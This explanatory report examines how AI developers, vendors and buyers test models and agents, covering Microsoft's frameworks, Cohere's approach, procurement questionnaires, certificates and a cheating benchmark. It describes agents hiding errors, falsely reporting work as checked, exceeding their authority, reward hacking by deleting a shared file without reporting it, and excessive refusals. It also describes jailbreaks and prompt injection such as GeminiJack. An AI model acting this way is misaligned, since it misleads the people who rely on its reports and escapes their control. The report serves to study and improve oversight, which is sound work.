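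Both sides may be right about the same team. If a manager hires three testers to protect the company's image, the team grows, but the new testers will spend most of their time on image-related tests. Whether this reduces other testing depends, as in the multitask model, on whether both kinds need the same people. The studies suggest that testing competes with product development for engineers, whom companies prefer to assign to building models, but no study in this literature measured how one kind of test affected another.

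Even without commercial pressure, testers might not choose the tests that the public wants. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy.

### How Microsoft reviews a product

Microsoft's programme shows how one large company now organises this work, though the evidence is Microsoft's own account, with case studies it chose. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that Microsoft's product teams must follow.

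A team first answers a few factual questions about what it is building, and an automated system assigns requirements based on the answers. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms or applications. Others apply only in some scenarios, such as when a product acts as an agent or can hold emotionally sensitive conversations. The team then identifies the risks, measures them, adds safeguards and measures again. For high-impact products, central staff run further tests. Their benchmarks cover hazardous content, fair representation of people, AI companionship, agents' abilities and biology research, among other things.

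All three framings are visible in this process. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of "legal and policy risks", and it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws as part of its compliance work. It also wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that building trustworthy AI "is good for business". But its criteria for an extra review, called a Sensitive Use review, concern harm to people. A product needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases, while its ordinary pre-release reviews covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features.

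Microsoft says Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for users, had a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three criteria mentions autonomy, so reviewers seem to interpret them broadly. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses. They were most concerned about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection, harmful output, and inaccuracy. The product team then tested whether Cowork resisted the attacks, stuck to its task, and based its answers on relevant material. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures or point of comparison. Cowork must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission.

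These are mostly security and reliability tests. The case study mentions no test of whether Cowork hides its mistakes or claims to have done work it has not, which are the forms of misalignment most likely to cause trouble in an office. A check that it stays on task might catch some of this by accident.

Microsoft describes its content tests in more detail. It tested an image generator, MAI-Image-1, without filters to see what the model would produce, and then repeated the tests with filters on, using its own adversarial prompts and a public benchmark. A separate child safety review found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested images of children. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Testing a model without its filters is also a basic step in dangerous-capability evaluation, so some of this experience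 could carry over to that work.

### Microsoft's framework for dangerous capabilities

Microsoft covers dangerous capabilities in a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It applies to models that are subject to the frontier-model rules of the EU, California or New York, and to models that the company fine-tunes (trains further) using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A product team that only connects somebody else's model to a few tools would not reach that threshold.

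Microsoft staff first screen a model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which the company regards as precursors of dangerous abilities. They avoid benchmarks on which the best models typically score 70% or more, since these leave little room to detect progress. They screen the model during training, at two points after training, and before deployment, then again at least every six months.

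Microsoft assesses a model more deeply if it shows frontier abilities. Testers try to draw out the most it can do, for instance by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools. They also consider how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Then they rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical for each capability. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, a model rates medium if it gives some help to an expert with a relevant PhD who is developing a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with only a general scientific or technical education. Microsoft may deploy a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or below. The company has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating that far. Senior executives or their delegates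 make the final decision.

The framework is much less detailed on misalignment. It lists "loss of control", meaning that a model undermines people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down, but sets no risk levels for it. Microsoft states that it is still researching how to evaluate this before deployment and how much risk to accept. The same is true of large-scale manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies, including an earlier version of Microsoft's, on 65 criteria. It found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies described research plans instead.

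The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The 2026 version added loss of control and manipulation, and Microsoft presents the update in its change log as following new rules in the EU, New York and California. In this case, legal pressure apparently directed the company's attention towards catastrophic risks. How far it changed the testing is less clear, because Microsoft also says in its transparency report that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

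### Protected or isolated

Keeping dangerous-capability evaluations separate from product reviews helps protect the evaluations from launch deadlines and competing work. A product manager with a launch date has an incentive to skip a slow test that customers will never ask about. Under the framework, the manager cannot skip it, because the law's definition of a frontier model and the screening results determine whether the evaluation takes place. Experts outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in independent evaluators. If product reviews double next year, the company need not take biologists away from testing for weapons risks. This separation is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of dividing the tasks between different people.

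The disadvantage is that some failures involve both the model and the product. Microsoft observes that risk increasingly depends on how people combine models, tools and permissions. An agent might behave well in laboratory tests, then conceal errors once it has access to a manager's inbox and a long list of tasks. The staff who assess the model aren't familiar with the inbox, the product reviewers look mainly for attacks and harmful content, and neither group has an agreed threshold for deception.

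Microsoft has built some connections between the two. The rewritten Standard includes scenario requirements for frontier models, meant to lead teams to the same expectations as the framework. Over 30% of Sensitive Use cases now involve agents or similar autonomy. The company has also held workshops, which drew more than 3,000 engineers, on new methods for anticipating agents' failures. These include misusing tools and acquiring permissions they should not have, which are at least related to misalignment.

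Separation probably helps with weapons and cyberattacks, where the tests require specialists and do not depend much on the product. It seems a worse fit for misalignment, which neither group can test for properly alone. This judgement is based on documents, and Microsoft's published counts of reviews and red-team operations cannot show whether one kind of testing has taken time from another.

### Cohere's case for enterprise risks

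Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, joined the same voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that led Microsoft to write its framework, but it came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what to test. Its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). Cohere (2025) wrote in its announcement that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

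The framework illustrates the approach with ratings of four possible harms in a business setting.

| Possible harm | Likelihood in a business | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory summaries of job applicants' CVs | High | High |
| Insecure code written for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories that sexually exploit children | Low | Very high |
| Malware for criminals | Low | High to very high |

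Cohere considers misuse unlikely because employers usually control what staff may do with company software. It also thinks research on catastrophic risks is too immature to support thresholds. In its view, studies of biological weapons cover access to information but not the other steps in causing harm, and they do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

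This position deserves more sympathy than safety researchers tend to give it. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest score of the twelve companies, 8% against a median of 18%, but a company that rejects capability thresholds will lose points on criteria that ask for them. A defender could add that Cohere's models are not the most capable available, so somebody planning an attack would probably use another one. According to The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*, Command A+ scores 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a difficult coding test. If Cohere has a limited number of testers, confirming that such a model cannot design a pathogen leaves them less time to test how it handles CVs, where the victims are real applicants who may never learn why they were rejected. Cohere even treats excessive caution as a possible harm, since a model that refuses more often to summarise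 CVs in languages other than English puts those applicants at a disadvantage. All this is consistent with a sincere focus on harm, even if it also suits Cohere's customers.

The best reply is that Cohere no longer controls who uses its models. In May 2026 it released Command A+ under an open-source licence (Cohere, 2026). VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports that this was Cohere's first release under such permissive terms. Anyone can download the model and run it on two high-end graphics chips. A criminal who does so is not bound by an employer's acceptable-use policy and can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, and Cohere cannot see what they do with it. The "low" likelihoods in the table assume workplace use, so they do not cover this person. Better models may still be available to them, but Cohere would have to test its own model to know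 how much it adds.

Cohere's rule for releasing a model can miss increases in dangerous capabilities. The company considers a new version ready if tests show "no significant regressions" from the last one. A model that had become much better at writing malware would pass, because that is not a regression, unless a test of harmful output happened to detect the change. Capabilities can also rise quickly between versions. Command A+ scored 25% on the coding test, up from 3% for its predecessor.

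Cohere's criticism of the research on biological weapons has some merit, but the remedy is a better test. Microsoft's deeper assessment already considers what a model adds to existing tools, which is close to the comparison Cohere found missing. A company could also avoid running a full evaluation on every model by screening for general abilities first, as Microsoft does, and stopping there if the model is weak.

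Cohere's published information about its tests reflects its priorities. Its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in October 2024, reports results on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Cohere's documentation page for Command A+ describes the model's abilities, training and hardware but gives no safety results, although the company may well have run tests that it does not report there.

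Cohere says it leaves out catastrophic thresholds because it does not yet trust the methods behind them. It nowhere suggests that bias tests used up the budget, so its explanation does not support calling this crowding out. Cutting its bias tests would give Cohere no new reason to test for biological weapons, and the same is true of the airline, which would never have run such tests anyway. Cohere would have a new reason if a customer requested the missing evaluations or a law required them.

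## What procurement questionnaires ask AI vendors

Business customers can request such evaluations before they sign a contract. Large organisations usually gather this kind of information by sending vendors a questionnaire while choosing between products. Each question gives the vendor a reason to prepare a good answer, and sometimes to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. A coalition of American public agencies, a cloud-security body and a civil-liberties organisation have each published a questionnaire about AI.

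### How a questionnaire enters a purchase

According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors hesitated when the city asked them about privacy and data use, and staff at other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and formed the GovAI Coalition, which responded to this problem with a template called the AI FactSheet, published in March 2024. By August 2025, the coalition had more than 850 member agencies. An agency can make the FactSheet part of its formal requirements or ask for it in an early conversation. San José's privacy office runs the city's review of technology purchases that involve AI.

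The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sets out a more formal procedure in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025). An ACLU employee first records whether the organisation wants the product partly for its generative AI. The vendor has to answer only if the product has generative features that nobody can switch off. A named person at the vendor then ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each question, explains each answer, and cites or attaches the evidence. The form goes back to an internal working group, which has its own column for notes.

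The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a long list of security measures, or "controls", called the AI Controls Matrix, and a companion questionnaire that turns them into questions. *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) explains that vendors can use the questionnaire to assess themselves and buyers can use it to assess vendors. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) includes space to justify each answer and give evidence. A vendor can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry instead of repeating them for every customer. One *STAR Registry Listing* (2025), for an insurance product called AI Hub, describes the questionnaire as a set of yes/no questions.

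None of these organisations publishes a list of answers that would rule a vendor out. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that the GovAI Coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the content. A buyer can follow up on a vague answer, but the vendor may refuse to elaborate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an agency that could not compare one translation product with competing bids because the vendor said its accuracy score was proprietary.

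Even a good answer may not bind the vendor unless the contract includes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classifies 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 3.0% address cybersecurity and 2.4% address fairness and accountability. The analysis recommends that states require a vendor fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract.

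### Counting the questions

Each item counts once in the table, under its main subject. "Data and security" covers where data come from, privacy, copyright, and protection against intruders. "Adversarial testing" covers how well a system withstands deliberate attacks and includes red teaming.

| Main subject | GovAI FactSheet | AI Controls Matrix (by title) | ACLU questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
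| Data and security | 3 | 164 | 29 |
| Bias | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Adversarial testing | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dangerous capabilities or misalignment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 15 | 75 | 13 |
| Total | 22 | 243 | 53 |

Kuehnert and colleagues count 23 questions in the FactSheet, but the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 22, not counting the spaces for the vendor's and system's names. The middle column is based on the titles in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. Bregkou (2026) reports in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that the current version has 247 controls and a questionnaire of 320 questions. The figure of 164 includes every control in 11 of the matrix's 18 domains, such as encryption and access management, except the three on adversarial testing. Someone else might move dozens of controls in or out of that row, but the numbers in the three rows below would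 hardly change.

In its AI FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition asks vendors which biases a system has, how they manage them, whether anyone has studied them, and how an agency can report them. It also asks about outliers and errors such as hallucinations, but not about attackers. A city could therefore receive a complete FactSheet for a chatbot that reveals residents' addresses in response to a cleverly worded request.

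The ACLU's nine questions on bias are harder to answer with generalities. They cover who ran each evaluation, whether the evaluators had financial ties to the company, which data and measures they used, whether the evaluation took place before or after release, and whether the company changed anything as a result. The vendor must also supply copies of its evaluations. A vendor that has never tested for bias can't answer these questions convincingly, so it has a reason to run a test if it wants the ACLU's business.

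The ACLU also asks about working conditions for the people who label training data, payment for artists and writers, and the effect of data centres on Indigenous communities. These problems would do the ACLU little or no harm, so it is asking out of concern for other people as well as for itself. But it doesn't ask about biological weapons or systems that deceive their users. A narrow focus on legal and reputational risk therefore can't fully explain the zeros in the table, since the ACLU looks further beyond its own interests than the other buyers and still has a zero.

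The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer to these subjects, but the titles of its controls are a poor guide to what they cover. Version 1.1 has 13 controls in a domain called Model Security, which Bregkou describes as covering threats such as model poisoning, prompt injection and unauthorised access, as well as the protection of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Every threat Bregkou lists involves someone attacking or stealing the model, rather than the model doing harm without an attacker.

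The matrix covers adversarial testing more thoroughly than its control titles suggest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) describe the evidence auditors should look for at a company that uses AI. They call for adversarial tests under at least six controls whose titles mention neither attacks nor penetration testing. Under "Input Validation", for example, auditors must confirm that the company regularly runs red-teaming exercises on its own AI applications. Under "Prompt Differentiation", they examine how the model responds to prompts written to override its instructions.

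The text also contains one test that is close to a misalignment evaluation. Under "Output Validation", the red team must cover "excessive agency", a security term for damaging actions by an AI system that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The control called "Agents Security Boundaries" sounds more relevant but requires no test in this version of the guidelines. Auditors instead check that the company has a policy on agents, trains its employees, approves tools after a risk assessment, monitors their use, and gets documentation from vendors.

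Newer government forms don't necessarily go further. GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), which vendors complete for government customers, has 37 items and limits each answer to 500 characters. Nine are in the section on data use and protection, and many others concern who can switch the AI features on and off. None is specifically about bias, adversarial testing, dangerous capabilities or misalignment, although one covers known risks in general. GovRAMP describes the form as a first point of contact, not a full procurement tool.

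### What vendors disclosed in 39 FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues studied the answers governments receive. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, then settled their disagreements. The scoring criteria came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

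Vendors did best at explaining a product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, and the same number got it on evaluation. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. No answer about performance metrics got the top score, which required detailed information on both the method and the results.

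The better answers were typically like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a vendor tested a chatbot for residents with 950 questions in English and 50 in Vietnamese, and it got 890 of the English questions and 10 of the Vietnamese ones right. Its accuracy would be 90%, but it would have failed four out of five Vietnamese questions. A city with many Vietnamese speakers would need to see the test data to notice this. None of the vendors had reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not compare the products' scores.

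The coalition makes completed FactSheets public and searchable, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, and some vendors treated the form as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Another answered the question about performance by saying that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. That figure is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Some officials had similar priorities. One said they did not want to get technical and cared about how a product solved the problem.

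Frank answers are also risky because they may become public. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that the coalition would keep their answers in a registry and might publish them. Even answers sent privately to a city may become public under freedom-of-information laws. Vendors worried about their intellectual property and about competitors learning how their products worked. Kuehnert and colleagues also count legal risk among the pressures on disclosure. A rejected applicant could use a detailed list of a product's biases in court, so a vendor's lawyer would probably object to providing one.

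Others could not answer because they rented the model from a developer such as OpenAI and had no access to information about its training data. Several suggested that the coalition add standard entries for common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

The participants had all chosen to work with the coalition, so they were probably more open than the average vendor. The scores measure disclosure rather than testing, so they can't show how many vendors the FactSheet prompted to run a test.

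Still, the findings make it seem unlikely that answering questionnaires takes engineers' time away from other tests. The interviewees at vendors included a marketing lead, two chief executives and the only person at a one-person firm. A marketing lead can write "high accuracy" in a box without an engineer's help. In the multitask model, a vendor that gives such an answer earns the reward for visible testing with almost no testing effort, so the answer does little to increase or reduce other testing. The ACLU's form could have a larger effect, good or bad, because somebody has to produce the reports it requests.

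Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation instead of treating them as evidence of quality. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest independent audits and trials before purchase. Some agencies already rely on security certificates, though these were not designed to show how a model behaves.

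### The federal condition on "unbiased AI"

The US federal government has attached stronger consequences to its questions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that requires the large language models agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

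In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order into purchasing rules. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. The rules do not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own acquisition letter on the principles. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

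At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for these materials:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which often includes test scores and known risks;
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox may be enough.

Many developers will have most of this already. An agency may ask for more, including the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of political prompts, such as requests for one speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it. A tester could then compare how often the model refuses, how much it writes and how many caveats it adds. Agencies can also ask for scores on honesty and accuracy, the instructions that the vendor gives the model but users don't see, and any changes the vendor made to comply with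 another country's regulations.

This kind of evidence is new, since the bias questions in the other questionnaires mostly concern characteristics such as race, sex and disability, but the method is familiar. An airline that has compared how its chatbot treats refund requests in fluent and broken English could adapt the same software to compare its responses to political prompts, which should take little extra work.

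The evidence is harder to interpret than it looks, because the two principles can conflict. Equal treatment makes sense for a pair of speeches about the minimum wage, but a truthful model should respond differently to a request for evidence that vaccines cause autism and a request for evidence that they don't. A vendor that scored its model only on symmetry would penalise it for being right. The results therefore depend a great deal on who chooses the pairs, so agencies have good reason to ask about methods as well as scores.

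Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor violates them and refuses to correct the problem. A poor answer on a GovAI FactSheet usually has no comparable consequence. Vendors that want federal business therefore have a strong reason to prepare for questions about political bias, even though the bias tests are optional under the memorandum.

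The condition also influences what red teams look for. Vought's list of additional items that agencies may request includes red teaming to protect against biased output, but nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a developer has one small red team, spending a week on political prompts could well leave less time for other tests. The memorandum creates this incentive, but it is not evidence that any developer has reduced its other testing.

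### Should buyers ask about catastrophic risk?

A city buying software to check building permits has good reason to leave biological weapons off its questionnaire. The city cannot test whether a model would help someone make such weapons, and neither can most of its vendors, because they rent their models. Its purchase hardly changes the danger, and the answers would not help it judge whether the software reads floor plans correctly. If cities added more questions on the subject, vendors would probably copy their answers from the model developer's website.

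Some buyers already get dangerous-capability evaluations without asking for them by name, because the ACLU and the federal government both request a system card, where frontier developers usually report them. The zeros in the table therefore understate what a buyer may receive. The GovAI FactSheet is less helpful because a vendor can complete it without naming the model or its developer. It asks for a general description of the model and suggests "large language model" as a possible answer. GovRAMP, however, requires vendors to list every outside model they use.

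The defence is right about who should run the tests, but it assumes that the developer has a reason to run them even if customers don't ask. The largest developers have safety policies, and some now have legal duties. A company like Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses and leaves catastrophic thresholds out of its framework, may have little reason to add them if no customer raises the subject. That could happen because each customer can reasonably decide that the subject is someone else's job.

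The federal memorandum shows that a large buyer can ask about more than its own intended use. Agencies must apply the neutrality condition to any language model they buy, however they plan to use it. Vought acknowledges that truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but the condition still covers such a tool. The government could likewise ask whether anyone has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks, even if it plans to use the model only to summarise incidents.

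Most buyers would need to ask only which model the product uses and where its developer has published the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations. The vendor could answer in minutes and reuse the answer for all its customers. One city would have little influence over a developer that had published nothing, but a coalition of 850 agencies might have some. More detailed questions would mostly produce paperwork, since few procurement officers could judge a study of biological weapons.

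### Agents inside the buyer's systems

Leaving the risk to the developer makes much less sense for misalignment, because an agent that deceives its user or exceeds its authority often harms the organisation that bought it first. Suppose the city's permit software can update records and send letters. It cannot open an applicant's fire-safety certificate, so it marks the certificate as checked and approves the permit. The city then has a false record, and possibly an unsafe building and a lawsuit. Both a compliance framing and a brand-risk framing therefore give the city a reason to ask about this risk, even if it cares only about itself.

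The existing questions would catch some of these failures. The GovAI Coalition asks how people monitor a system and whether they can override its outputs, but an official can't override an error the agent has hidden. The ACLU asks whether the system logs how users interact with it. Logs could show that the agent never opened the certificate, if someone compares them with what the agent reported.

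Security questions help mainly with agents that go beyond their permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for business customers, warns that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it may take there. OpenAI advises security teams to verify whom an agent acts for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. These checks could stop the permit agent from reading the city's payroll. They wouldn't necessarily stop it from recording a false approval, because it was allowed to update the permit record.

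A buyer could ask the vendor to test whether its agent misreports its work or exceeds its authority. The vendor would give the agent tasks that it cannot complete honestly, such as checking a file that won't open, and count how often it claims to have succeeded. Other tasks would tempt it to exceed an approval limit. The vendor already needs test accounts, sample records and logs to attack the agent as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, and could reuse them here. Security questionnaires could therefore make it less work to evaluate agents for misalignment.

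The answer would have to include numbers, since a vendor could truthfully tick "yes" after a very small test. Suppose it runs the agent on 50 typical applications and finds no false reports. If the agent's true rate of false reports is p, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)^50. That chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the test rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. A city that processes 10,000 applications a year could still face as many as 580 false reports. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, or ten false reports a year.

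Even a large test applies only to the version of the model the vendor tested, and the developer may replace that model a month after the sale. The GovAI Coalition and GovRAMP both ask whether customers can stay on an older version. A city with that option could ask the vendor to repeat the test on the new model before switching.

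## Certificates for business AI agents

Buyers who don't want to judge a vendor's answers themselves can ask for a certificate showing that an outside auditor has examined the vendor. Many questionnaires include this request. Companies that sell AI agents to businesses usually advertise SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and some now add ISO 42001.

### What the auditors examine

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants. CrafterQ, which sells an AI agent platform, lists SOC 2's five criteria as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A company that completes SOC 2 receives an accountant's report rather than a certificate. A Type I report covers the company's controls on one date, while a Type II report covers how they worked over several months.

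For the airline's chatbot, a SOC 2 auditor might check whether former employees can still log in to the booking database, or whether a second engineer approves each software change. The SOC 2 category most relevant to the chatbot's behaviour is processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately. But the auditor examines the controls the company described, and would not normally try to get the chatbot to issue an improper refund.

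ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organisation must identify the risks to its information, choose measures against them, assign responsibility for those measures, and correct what goes wrong. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, so it addresses some of the harms that compliance and brand-risk framings leave out.

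Even so, the organisation decides which tests to run and which results to accept. Suppose the airline tests the chatbot with 200 refund requests and it exceeds its limit in ten of them. A manager records the 5% failure rate, accepts it because staff review large refunds the next day, and schedules another test for the following year. The airline's process for managing risk works as described, so it could well keep the same ISO 42001 certificate as a competitor whose chatbot never exceeded the limit.

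Vendors tend to describe the certificate in broader terms. The business software company Salesforce told customers that auditors had validated its AI as "built and run with transparency and responsibility". This describes the company's practices, and customers can't infer from it how often an agent gives wrong advice.

The procedures are still worth auditing. Strict access controls limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, and a company with no testing process is unlikely to discover that its agent misbehaves.

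### Thirty agents and their certificates

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, from price to emergency stops. Twelve of the agents are chat products such as Claude Code, five mainly operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

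The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents had reached frontier levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four had any published safety evaluation of the agent at work.

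Companies documented compliance much better than safety results. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one compliance standard on record and 25 had no published safety results, so at least 20 had a standard but no published results. Probably somewhat fewer than 25 have a certificate, because the compliance field also counts laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and a company can claim to comply with a law without an auditor.

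Staufer and colleagues do not break down the compliance figure by type of agent. But at least 12 of the 13 enterprise platforms must have a standard, because four of the five agents without one are Chinese and none of the Chinese agents is an enterprise platform. The last column of the table covers eight safety fields per agent, including guardrails, risks evaluated, test results and known incidents.

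| Type of agent | Number | With a compliance standard | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 9 or 10 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 2 or 3 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 12 or 13 | 66% |

Enterprise platforms have the most complete record on compliance but the least complete on safety. Staufer and colleagues observe that these platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. This is unusually direct evidence that enterprise platform companies frame safety as compliance, at least in what they publish.

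The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry lists six attestations for the Salesforce product, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, but records "None found" for the risks evaluated, internal safety results and third-party testing. HubSpot reports SOC 2 compliance and a penetration test for its Breeze agents but has not published the test's method or results.

*HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, from the review site G2, reports a test of one of HubSpot's agents on 50 customer-service tasks. The agent passed 18.5 of them on average and scored 69% for complying with policy. G2 counts a missing task as a failure, so the agent may be better than its score. Nobody could have estimated either number from a SOC 2 report.

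A certificate doesn't rule out a serious security flaw either. Google's Gemini Enterprise has many ISO and SOC certificates. But according to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry, Google received a report in June 2025 of "GeminiJack", a prompt injection that could extract a company's data without any user clicking on anything.

Staufer and colleagues also reported different findings for two Google products. For Gemini Enterprise, they found certificates and no safety evaluations. For Gemini CLI, a tool mostly for programmers, the AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* entry lists the certificates as unclear but cites safety tests in Google's model cards. The difference probably comes from what Google tells each group of customers, or from how the researchers read it. A lack of expertise or access can't explain it, because Google's models presumably power both products.

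Staufer and colleagues may have missed some tests, because they used only public information and received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. For example, they found no third-party testing of Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity that works with very little supervision. But gend.co's *Perplexity Comet Security* mentions that Trail of Bits, a security firm, has published an account of an audit that Perplexity commissioned.

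The counting rules also make the gap look larger. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and finding none may be good news. A test of the underlying model alone generally does not count as a test of the agent, so an enterprise platform that runs on Claude gets no credit for Anthropic's evaluations. Staufer and colleagues have good reason for this rule, because much of an agent's dangerous behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning.

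None of this shows that certificates displace other tests. Most enterprise vendors rent their models and could not have run a proper dangerous-capability evaluation with or without a SOC 2 audit. But they could have tested whether their agents exceed their authority or misreport their work.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan gives an agent ordinary work and counts the runs in which the agent cheats.

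*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for cheating, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times because an agent may cheat in one run and not in the next. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

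Of the 20 models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did fairly well, cheating in 8.0% of runs, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most of all, in 62.8%.

One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, but a buyer could not have learned this from a certificate. An audit of Google's security management would presumably come out the same whichever model a customer's agent used. The information is easy to act on, because nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let customers choose among models from several developers.

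Buyers should look beyond the overall score, which is the average of 25 cheating rates. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. If the first model's one scenario involved deleting shared files, a company that wanted an agent to tidy its servers should avoid that model, but a company that wanted help with letters might prefer it because it never cheated in the other scenarios.

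Gray Swan runs the models in its own environments, but a vendor's product has different instructions, tools and approval steps. Permit software built on Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat far less than 62.8% of the time if a person approved every change, or it might cheat in ways that none of the 25 scenarios covers. Buyers also can't examine the test items, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data.

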